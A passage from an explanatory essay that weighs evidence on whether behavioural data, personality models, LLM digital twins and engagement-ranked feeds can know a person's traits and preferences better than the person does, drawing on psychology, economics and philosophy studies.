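| Watching TV | 0.55 | 0.39 |
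| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Being with other people | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Only three of the 20 differences were statistically significant. The students' own ratings were more accurate for arguing, and the others' ratings were more accurate for attending class and talking one-on-one. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference, so any single row is weak evidence for a theory. Combining both ratings raised the average correlation to 0.33, which suggests that each group noticed things the other missed.

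These correlations probably understate how well people know themselves. A student who usually argues a lot may have argued little during those four days, and students may have had different "average" people in mind. The same problems affected the other raters, so it is still fair to compare their accuracy with the students' own. The comparison covers only behaviour that a microphone can pick up.

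A company doesn't have to be very accurate about this kind of behaviour to beat the person. The students' ratings of their phone use correlated only 0.37 with the recordings, and a phone company could probably do better with last month's call log.

### Traits that people misjudge in themselves

Vazire's *self-other knowledge asymmetry model* predicts whether people or those around them will judge a trait more accurately. People should be better at judging their own hard-to-observe traits, such as anxiety, because they feel their own nerves while their colleagues may see only a calm face. They should be worse at judging traits that are clearly good or bad to have, such as intelligence, because wanting to be clever may bias their judgment.

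The model sorts traits into four areas according to who judges them accurately: both the person and others (the "open area"), only the person (the "hidden area"), only others (the "blind spot"), or neither (the "unknown area").

Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested the model on abilities, which have the advantage that ratings can be checked against performance tests. They tested six abilities in 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds, and collected ratings from the teenagers and their peers. Self-ratings and peer ratings were both somewhat accurate for numerical intelligence and creativity. In the younger group, only the peer ratings were accurate for verbal intelligence.

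*Believing in one's abilities*, which summarises this and later studies, reports that verbal intelligence was often in the blind spot, while the abilities to understand oneself and to get on with others were mostly in the hidden area.

This supports the model only in part. Being good with numbers is about as flattering as being good with words, so evaluativeness doesn't explain why teenagers judged their numerical ability more accurately than their verbal ability. Perhaps marks in mathematics give them clearer feedback.

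A company is also an outside observer, though an unusual one, since it may see Anna's late-night searches but never her face. If the model is right, a profile has the best chance of judging Anna more accurately than she judges herself on traits that show up in her data and that she has reason to flatter herself about, such as how careful she is with money.

### Facebook Likes against friends

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) is the best-known evidence for the trait claim. In the study, 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-question personality questionnaire. Predictions from their Facebook Likes correlated at 0.56 with their questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. The model needed about 100 Likes to match the average human judge. The University of Cambridge announced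 that the model was more accurate than most friends and family, and that only a spouse could rival it.

The figure of 0.56 is much higher than the correlation of about 0.22 that Perla and colleagues found across the field. The long questionnaire may explain some of the gap because its scores are less noisy.

The comparison also favoured the model because it was trained to reproduce participants' own questionnaire scores, and the friends were not. If Ben considers himself shy but all his friends find him outgoing, a model that predicts "shy" is scored as more accurate than the friends, regardless of who is right about him.

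Vazire and Mehl describe the same problem in older research on friends and family. Studies that checked predictions against people's own reports of their daily lives tended to find that people knew themselves best. When researchers checked predictions against laboratory behaviour or records of life outcomes instead, other people did at least as well.

The volunteers' own answers were the standard for accuracy, so the model could at best match them. The phrase "more accurate than those made by humans" in the title can therefore refer only to people's judgements of others.

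### How a model could beat its own training data

A model can still measure a trait better than the questionnaire it learned from. Some people answer carelessly or on a bad day, but fitting the model to thousands of people largely cancels out these random errors. Its prediction for Ben may therefore contain less noise than his own answers. If people with particular Likes tend to make the same error, such as exaggerating their love of theatre, that error doesn't cancel out.

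The correlation of 0.56 can tell us how inaccurate self-report would have to be for the model to win. Call the correlation between self-report and the real trait s, and the correlation between the model and the real trait m. Put all three measures on a scale with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Then:

self-report = s × trait + error

model = m × trait + a different error

The correlation between self-report and the model is the product of the two lines, averaged across people. If the two errors are unrelated to the trait and to each other, every term that contains an error averages to zero. The average of the squared trait is 1, so the correlation equals s × m. The correlation in the study was 0.56, so m = 0.56/s.

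The model is more accurate than self-report when m is greater than s, which happens when s² is less than 0.56, or s is less than about 0.75.

| If self-report's correlation with the trait is | The model's must be | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.62 | Self-report |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | Self-report |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Neither |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | Model |
| 0.60 | 0.93 | Model |

An s below 0.56 is impossible under these assumptions, because m would have to be greater than 1.

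Nobody knows the true value of s for a trait such as extraversion, because finding it would take a perfect measure of the trait, but retests provide a clue. In the 2013 Likes study, the openness test had a retest correlation of 0.50, and predictions from Likes correlated with test scores at 0.43. If people make only random errors, the retest correlation equals s × s, so s is 0.71 and the model's accuracy is 0.43/0.71, or 0.61. The test would then be clearly more accurate than the model, even though 0.43 is close to 0.50. Consistent misjudgements could reverse this, because they lower s without lowering the retest correlation.

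The assumption that the errors are unrelated favors the model. If 0.10 of the 0.56 comes from errors that the Likes and the answers share, such as the exaggerated love of theatre, then s × m is only 0.46, and self-report would have to fall below 0.68 for the model to be more accurate. If 0.20 comes from shared errors, self-report would have to fall below 0.60.

### Friend counts and drug use

Comparing both sets of scores with an external criterion avoids this guesswork. Youyou and colleagues tested how well the personality scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's scores predicted some outcomes better than people's self-ratings did, but often only slightly. For the size of people's social networks, the correlations were 0.24 for the model and 0.23 for self-ratings, which explain 5.8 and 5.3 percent of the variation.

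An obvious objection is that Likes may directly reveal the outcome being predicted. If open people are more likely than others to use cannabis, the model would learn to predict high openness for anyone who Likes a cannabis page. Its openness score would then partly reflect drug use, so it would predict drug use well even if it measured openness badly.

Even a small leak of this sort would be enough to make the worse measure of the trait the better predictor of the outcome. Suppose self-report has a correlation of 0.8 with a trait and the model has 0.7, which fits the agreement of 0.56, and the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with drug use. If the scores predict drug use only through the trait, self-report will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 with drug use and the model 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If 1 percent of the variation in the model's scores comes directly from drug use, apart from the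 trait, the model's correlation with drug use rises to about 0.31.

The leak is plausible, because the 2013 study had already predicted drug use and party membership directly from Likes. It could also explain the model's lead on network size, which is only 0.01, since people with more friends probably come across more pages to Like. The objection seems weaker for physical health, which fewer pages reveal. But Likes also reveal age, so a trait score predicted from them could contain some information about age and predict health for that reason. A good test would remove the Likes connected with an outcome, adjust for age and gender, and check whether the model still had an advantage.

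A company that only wants to forecast drug use has no reason to care about leaks, because it can use any clue. But the model's predictions should then be compared with people's own answers rather than with predictions from their personality scores. Nobody works out how many Facebook friends they have from their extraversion score, so a fair comparison would ask them for the number.

### Forecasting your own behaviour

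Voting suits this comparison because official records show who turned out. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared pre-election phone surveys with those records for 29,403 people over three elections. Many people who said they would vote did not, and between 29 and 56 percent of those who said they wouldn't vote did. Records of past voting predicted turnout substantially better than people's own forecasts.

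The behavioural records clearly predicted turnout better than people's own forecasts did, without any machine learning. But the records contained nothing that the voters had forgotten. People's memories of their past voting also predicted turnout at least as well as their forecasts did, so they had the relevant information but didn't use it well.

Strangers can also improve on people's forecasts of their own behavior. *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* (Rogers) describes campaign phone calls to 4,463 people. Among those who said they would vote, people the callers rated "100% likely to vote" turned out at twice the rate of those they rated unlikely. A second study traced the callers' accuracy to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. Some people presumably knew they might not vote and preferred not to admit it, so a wrong answer to a pollster isn't always a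 failure of self-knowledge.

Psychologists who study the *planning fallacy*, people's habit of underestimating how long their own tasks will take, suggest that people make these honest mistakes because they imagine how their plan will unfold and ignore how similar plans turned out. Outsiders pay more attention to the past. If Ben has finished his last five reports late, his colleagues will expect the sixth to be late too, while Ben thinks about the free afternoon he has set aside for it.

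Outsiders lose this advantage when they know what a person plans to do but not what that person has done before. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 bets on Manifold, a site where people use play money to bet on questions such as "Will I go to the gym three times this week?" The price of a bet shows how likely the crowd thinks it is that the answer will be yes. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. For bets on outside events, the gap was only 0.9 points.

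Trades by the person whose goal it was supplied 38 percent of the movement towards the right answer, compared with 9 percent for people who had posted questions about outside events. Some of these people probably already knew the outcome when they traded, for example because illness had kept them from the gym, rather than predicting it. The study also can't show how accurate people's initial forecasts were, because 95 percent of the bets opened at the site's default of 50 percent.

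Together, the voting and betting studies suggest that whether a profile predicts better than the person depends mostly on whether it includes a record of the same behaviour. A supermarket with two years of Anna's receipts should predict her next purchase of oat milk better than she can. It has no such advantage in predicting whether she will go vegan in January, an idea she has only just started thinking about.

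Simple checklists haven't clearly beaten people's own judgements in psychiatry either. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition of self-harm* found that questions from several risk scales, even in combination, predicted repeat self-harm no better than the patients' or clinicians' own assessments. In *The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk*, Skeem and colleagues (2013) asked 86 high-risk psychiatric inpatients how likely they were to become violent, and compared their answers with two short risk tools. According to Psychiatric News (2013), the researchers concluded that the patients' self-perceptions "hold promise". These tools use far less information than a company's profile, so the results are only weak evidence that people can predict themselves as well as a profile can. But the patients' answers were useful even though they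 had reasons to play down their risk.

### Being wrong about your reasons

People can also be mistaken about why they choose things. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which they would rather have an AI help them write. Afterwards, the participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, with an average rank of 2.06 out of 4, compared with 2.18 for effort. But their 750 choices depended mainly on how much effort an email would take and had no overall relation to urgency.

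The researchers then built simple rules to predict the choices:

| Rule | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Weights from what people said mattered | 57.7% |
| Equal weights for all four factors | 58.9% |
| Weights from what people chose | 61.3% |

The paper calls this a "complete preference inversion", which overstates the difference between average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The behavioural rule predicted only about four more choices in a hundred correctly than the stated rule, and its weights described the whole group rather than each individual. Nobody asked the participants to predict their own choices. Someone may know that they want help with a particular email without being able to explain why.

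### Language models that imitate one person

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to build *digital twins*, simulations that answer new questions as a particular person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate the person, and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a major American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

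The model gave the participants' first answers 68.85 percent of the time, while the participants repeated them 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing the first number by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the model is 85 percent as accurate as the participants. Even on this measure, the participants did better than the model, although they weren't trying to predict anything and some had presumably changed their minds.

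The 85 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. Random guessing would be right about 27 percent of the time, which scores 33 percent on this scale. A model that knew only the person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71 percent. *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, the paper's 2026 revision, reports that on questions held back from the model, it scored 83 percent with the interview, 82 percent with questionnaires, 86 percent with both and 74 percent with demographic facts alone.

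Results were weaker for decisions about money. In five economic games with real payments, predictions based on the interviews weren't significantly more accurate than predictions based on demographic facts. This matters because the games are closer to recorded behaviour than survey questions are.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave digital twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, and the correlation is between people's answers and their twins' answers.

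| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers did not significantly change accuracy. They did improve the correlation, but it was still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

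The first column of numbers is misleading because most people give similar answers to most questions. Suppose people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average and Anna rates it at 90. A model with no information about anyone can answer 60 every time and be close for most people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) therefore subtracted the average answer and tested whether language models could predict what was left, which for Anna would be the extra 30 points.

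Across four datasets, the models explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variation in these differences. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concluded that when models predict personality from people's writing, a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that digital twins' answers differ too little from one another, because the models tend towards average answers.

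People's opinions are stable enough to predict, at least in part. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, participants answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61 percent of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable. Most of that stable variation was specific to the question, like Anna's taste for jazz, rather than a general habit of giving high ratings. The participants' earlier answers recovered 58 percent of this question-specific part, while the language model's simulated answers recovered about 10 percent.

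Better models may not be enough to close the gap. In one of the datasets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older GPT-4.1, and training models on people's answers made their predictions of these specific differences worse. An ordinary regression using the same personal records did better than the language model, explaining 15 percent of the variation in one dataset compared with 5 percent. The regression had the advantage of also using other participants' answers to the question, which companies often have too.

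Most of these twins are also built from interviews and questionnaires, so they depend on what people say about themselves, whereas a company usually starts from purchases and clicks. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that published research lacks twins built from data that companies routinely collect, such as loyalty programme records.

Specialised models are improving, though. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, which predicts answers, choices and other behaviour that the researchers have removed from a person's records. Its average accuracy across 29 kinds of behaviour was 0.504, compared with 0.382 to 0.418 for four other models, and it came first in 28 of them. That is a large improvement in a field where most gains are small. But the test compared Chiron with other models, and the people themselves might have predicted their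 own choices more accurately if asked.

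## When behaviour misstates what a person wants

Even if a model could predict every video Anna will watch next month, the company would still need an assumption to infer what she wants from what she watches. The usual one is *revealed preference*, the idea from economics that if people choose one thing when they could have had another, they prefer it. Companies rely on this assumption when their recommenders count each viewing as a sign of liking, or when they test two versions of an app and keep the one people use for longer.

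Anna's choice of bicycle is fairly good evidence of what she wants, because she compares several, spends her own money and can walk away. Her behaviour is weak evidence when she acts on impulse or habit. If the next video starts by itself and she keeps watching, or she opens an app at the bus stop because she always does, she hasn't compared it with the alternatives.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

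### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this example into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. They split the person into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which cares about how the evening goes overall. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

Two probabilities determine how long the person stays. One is q, the probability after each item that the reflective self would still gain from another. If q = 0.8, the reflective self always wants the first item, wants a second with probability 0.8, a third with probability 0.64, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/(1 − q), so the reflective self wants 5 items on average.

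The person would like to leave once their reflective self has had enough, but after each item, starting with the last one they wanted, their impulsive self carries on with probability p. The expected number of unwanted items is p/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1.

Every item also takes time that the person could have spent on something else, and the model sets the value of that time at 1. If a wanted item is worth 1.5 on average, it brings a net gain of 0.5. An unwanted item is worth nothing, so it costs 1. Therefore:

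session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = 0.5/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

With q fixed at 0.8, this gives:

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | −1.5 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the average session 50% longer, bringing it to nine items, but turns a benefit of 1.5 into a loss of 1.5. A company that measures only session length would consider this an improvement. It could also have reached nine items by keeping p at 0.5 and raising q to 0.875, in which case the person would want eight of the nine items and gain 3. Because the average session length is the same in both cases, even a company that only wanted to make its users happy couldn't tell from session length whether it was succeeding.

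The loss of 1.5 in the last row of the table applies to someone who opens the app out of habit or underestimates how long they will stay. In the paper's model, the reflective self instead decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts what will happen. Once p passes about 0.71, a visit is no longer worthwhile and the person stays away. If a company kept raising p, sessions would therefore grow to about 7.5 items and then fall to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts.

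Engagement can misstate what people want even when they aren't acting on impulse. Suppose Ben wants to mend a tap. Ten videos that each bring him a net gain of 0.2 keep him watching for twice as long as five that each bring 0.5, but his total gain is 2 instead of 2.5.

The model shows that longer sessions can leave people worse off, but it contains no data on how often this happens, so researchers have to ask people to find out.

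### Comparing feeds with what people say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the engagement-based algorithm of Twitter, now called X, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then judged both sets, mixed together in random order.

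The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the newest ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the newest tweets varied.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
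| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Yet people said they only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the newest ones overall, and they liked its political tweets less. This suggests that time spent is not a good measure of what people want.

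The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of their roughly twenty. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But hostility fell mainly because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make their feeds more one-sided.

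That result is tentative, because nobody used this feed and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the tweets available for it. A real service could search millions of tweets and might find polite opponents whom people would be happy to read. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. The study can't show how common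 this gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have it.

In interviews, participants chose from 15 posts to build a news feed for a fictional person, such as a young conservative. Most were happier with the result than with a feed ranked by the posts' total engagement. They put more trustworthy sources at the top and mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did.

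This seems to conflict with the one-sided feeds on Twitter, but Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to read themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked people to decide what somebody else should see. Anna might include posts from both parties in a stranger's feed but scroll past one party's posts in her own.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people rank their own X feeds by values such as caring, tradition and wealth. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. If Anna sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 5 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 4 points.

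In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their feed, one ranked by X's algorithm and the other ranked by the researchers according to a value important to the participant. People correctly identified the second version 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised the resulting feed in 72.6 percent of trials if they had changed one weight, and in 61.5 percent if they had changed more.

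For people who could adjust all 19 weights, the order of posts in their feeds barely correlated with X's order (0.06). The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, which assumes that people would prefer the feeds they had set up. But sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a correlation near zero, and the experiments tested whether people could recognise their feeds, not whether they liked them.

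### Why more behavioural data can't settle the question

Without further assumptions, a company can't work out what Anna wants from her behaviour, however much data it collects. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. What someone does depends both on what they want and on how they turn their wants into actions, including any mistakes they make. The company sees only the result, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to work out both.

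Suppose that every night at midnight, Anna watches another video instead of going to bed. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of the video to her | Value of sleep to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the video | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option |
| She wants to sleep | 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Watches regardless of what she wants |

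All three predict the same behaviour on every future night, so another year of viewing records wouldn't help the company choose between them. Records of her other behaviour wouldn't help either, because any behaviour fits any set of wants if the company can assume she makes whatever mistakes it likes.

Scientists often settle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the way of choosing turns any explanation into its opposite and adds only a few instructions to the program. The theory that Anna always does what she wants is therefore about as simple as the theory that she always does the opposite.

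The realistic explanation may be that she wants to sleep but gives in when she is tired and the next video starts by itself. This explanation is probably more complicated than any row in the table, because it must specify when she gives in and how often. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point informally but don't prove it.

People reject the theory that Anna always does the opposite of what she wants. Their reason is what they already believe about human beings, which her viewing records don't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*. Kleinberg and colleagues make one when they decide that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones.

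A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Anna watches the video on 73 percent of nights and goes to bed on 27 percent, the company would infer that the video's value to her is 1 higher than sleep's, because 73/27 is about e. That inference is wrong if Anna wants to sleep but gives in on 73 percent of nights.

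What a company assumes about how people choose also affects how much it can learn about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning which actions are best for them. If the observer assumes only that this person eventually does about as well as possible, it can learn their favourite option in each situation but not how they would rank the others. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can also estimate the rest of the ranking.

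A company could instead try to detect the mistakes directly, but Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that this can be impossible too. Suppose half of a podcast's episodes are good, and Ben misremembers a fifth of the bad ones as good, so 60 percent seem good to him. He will then behave exactly like an unbiased listener of a podcast with 60 percent good episodes, so a company that sees only his choices can't tell the two listeners apart.

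An experiment can reveal some biases. If Ben has a strong confirmation bias, he discounts evidence against what he already believes. The company could give him a long run of bad episodes. An unbiased listener would give up on the podcast, while Ben would keep playing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a test can identify confirmation bias, but it fails for some other biases and requires the company to make its service worse on purpose.

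It is more practical to ask Anna whether she would rather have gone to bed. The company still has to assume that she knows the answer and is trying to give it, because answering a question is also behaviour, and someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted might also say the opposite. That assumption is usually reasonable, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed people's judgements of their own values.

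### When people's answers mislead

Defenders of behavioural data can reply that people's answers often describe who they would like to be. Suppose Anna says she wants documentaries about climate policy but watches a baking contest every night. She might lack willpower, or she might love baking contests and be embarrassed to admit it. If she loves them, her viewing history shows what she wants better than her answer does. A company that replaced the contests with documentaries would be holding her to an idealised picture of herself.

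Sometimes people have no settled preference to report. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study said of other users that "some days they might be feeling liberal, other days something else". Two participants wanted to build trustworthy feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they ended up with feeds much like the engagement-based one.

What people say they want can also be too vague to use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data on 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and had then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Those who cared more about a quality tended to prefer models that other people considered strong on it. But they didn't give higher ratings to answers that scored well on text measures designed to capture that quality.

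Concrete requests were more informative. When people asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, length counted for less in their ratings, even in other conversations. A company knows what to change when someone writes "make it shorter", but has to guess what the person considers factual when they write "be factual". Even so, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of what everyone likes. Most people had about six conversations in the data, too few to estimate individual tastes well.

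News readers' lists of interests have a similar weakness. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 people had listed with the articles they opened. A person's list included their most-read category in 77 percent of cases, but when the researchers shuffled the lists between readers, the figure was still 62 percent, presumably because many people choose the same popular categories. The lists also missed much of the variety in what people read. The average overlap between listed and most-read categories was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means they are identical.

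Behaviour is still not a safe substitute for asking people what they want. Anna's vague answer about documentaries doesn't show that she is glad to be awake at one in the morning, but it is a reason to ask her something more specific, such as whether she wants the videos to stop at eleven.

### Combining behaviour with answers

Companies have far more behavioural data than survey answers, so most proposals use a few answers to interpret a lot of behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay. If people in the worked example wanted five items on average but stayed for nine, four were unwanted. Solving p/(1 − p) = 4 gives p = 0.8, which the company couldn't work out from session lengths alone. The company shouldn't simply minimise unwanted time, though, because it could do that by driving everyone away.

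A company could also ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. In the worked example with p = 0.8, the model predicts that a three-item session breaks even on average and a nine-item session loses 1.5. With p = 0.5, a nine-item session gains about 2.2, because people who stay that long usually wanted most of the items. The company could run this survey for each type of content, then treat long sessions as a good sign for some types and a warning for others.

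Milli and colleagues mention two other approaches. One uses passive engagement, such as lingering on a post, only to the extent that it predicts what people say they value. The other uses people's return visits to the service, on the theory that coming back is more deliberate than clicking the next item. That assumption seems plausible for a weekly cookery programme, but less so for an app that someone opens forty times a day out of habit.

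Economists have faced the same problem for longer. Surveys can cover options that nobody has offered yet, while records show what people did when the choice was real. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), earlier methods for combining the two kinds of data had to restrict how survey answers and choices could differ, and mostly needed both from the same people. A company can meet the second requirement by surveying its own users. The first is harder, because the company is trying to find out how far Anna's answers differ from her choices, and why.

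Users can also combine the two signals themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system takes the posts that X's algorithm has selected and re-sorts them by the user's values, so predicted engagement still determines which posts are available. Some platforms let people add break reminders to their feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies that a reminder makes little difference in a feed that is easy to leave, but could shorten sessions considerably and leave people better off in a feed with a high p. Kim and colleagues' participants doubted that companies would favour such changes while they earn money from engagement, and one complained that the existing controls are hidden in the settings.

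## Whether predicting a person amounts to knowing them

Suppose a company could predict everything Anna will do next month, and everything she would say if it asked her what she wants. Some philosophers think it still wouldn't know her the way she knows herself. Others reply that she may not know herself very well.

### Razinsky's two arguments

Razinsky argues that understanding yourself differs in kind from having accurate information about yourself. If Anna loses her job, her data may show when it happened and roughly how upset she was. But what the loss means to her depends on how she connects it with the rest of her life, which she keeps revising. Her attempts to understand herself also change her, so an outsider would have to know about them too.

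Razinsky tests this on an example from Harari, who realised at 21 that he was gay. Harari wonders whether software could have found this out when he was 14 by tracking whether his eyes followed men or women on a beach. Razinsky answers that a record of where a boy looks differs from a man's understanding of himself as gay, which includes any struggle or relief that led him to it.

That seems right, but it weakens the popular claim less than Razinsky suggests. The software would still have identified an important fact about Harari that he didn't know. A government that punished gay people could act on that fact without knowing how he felt about being gay. Razinsky accepts that algorithms can learn some things about people before they do, and objects only to calling this better knowledge of the person.

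The other argument starts from how badly people know themselves. Razinsky describes someone whose friends all know about his outbursts of rage, though he hardly admits to having a temper. His denial is as much a part of him as the anger. In the same way, a complete recording of someone's life would leave out what they notice, exaggerate and forget, which is much of what makes them different from other people. Razinsky concludes that a company gets further from the person as it gets closer to a picture without these distortions.

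But the friends in this example know about both Ben's anger and his denial of it. A company could also record that Ben calls himself calm but sends furious messages. The argument shows that a full description of Ben must include his mistakes about himself, but an outsider could still give that description.

Razinsky also cites the philosopher Ursula Renz, who holds that people have special access to their passing states, such as sensations, and to their standing attitudes, such as values and intentions. They learn about their character traits and abilities largely from outside sources, including other people's opinions. If Renz is right, a profile is more likely to correct Anna about how patient she is than about what she intends to do.

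### Forecasts and decisions

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the Harvard philosopher Richard Moran explains what is special about how people know their own plans. If you ask Anna whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. If you ask whether she intends to go vegan in January, she thinks about animals, money and giving up cheese. She forms an intention when she reaches an answer, so she knows what she intends by making up her mind.

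Suppose a shopper is deciding whether to go vegan, and her supermarket predicts with 90 percent confidence that she will buy milk in February. The forecast may be excellent, but it doesn't settle whether she should go vegan. If she concludes from it that she has evidently decided against the idea, she is mistaking a prediction of her decision for the decision itself. Ignoring the forecast would be just as foolish, because if nine in ten similar customers gave up, she probably needs a better plan than they had.

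*Listening to algorithms* (Doyle, 2024) applies this kind of view to software. One example is Amazon's Halo wristband, which estimated people's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd for a wearer to announce that she is angry when her only evidence is the wristband's estimate. Doyle compares this with convicting a defendant because people like him tend to commit crimes. In both cases the evidence is about a group, and the individual can reasonably ask to be treated as an exception.

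The objection applies only to someone who accepts the verdict without thinking. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, replies that people can use such evidence sensibly. Someone deciding whether to have children, for example, could find out how parents with similar lives and personalities feel about having had them. Doyle (2019), in *Aiding self-knowledge*, argues that an expert sometimes knows what attitude a person would hold after reflecting in a certain way. Telling the person doesn't by itself give them self-knowledge, because they don't hold the attitude yet.

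Moran's account works best for beliefs and intentions. Anna can't settle whether she is hungry, or whether she finds women attractive, by weighing reasons. This also makes the wristband example weaker than it looks, because people can be angry without having decided to be, and others sometimes notice the anger before they do.

### Mistakes about motives

The best-known evidence against trusting people's accounts of themselves comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

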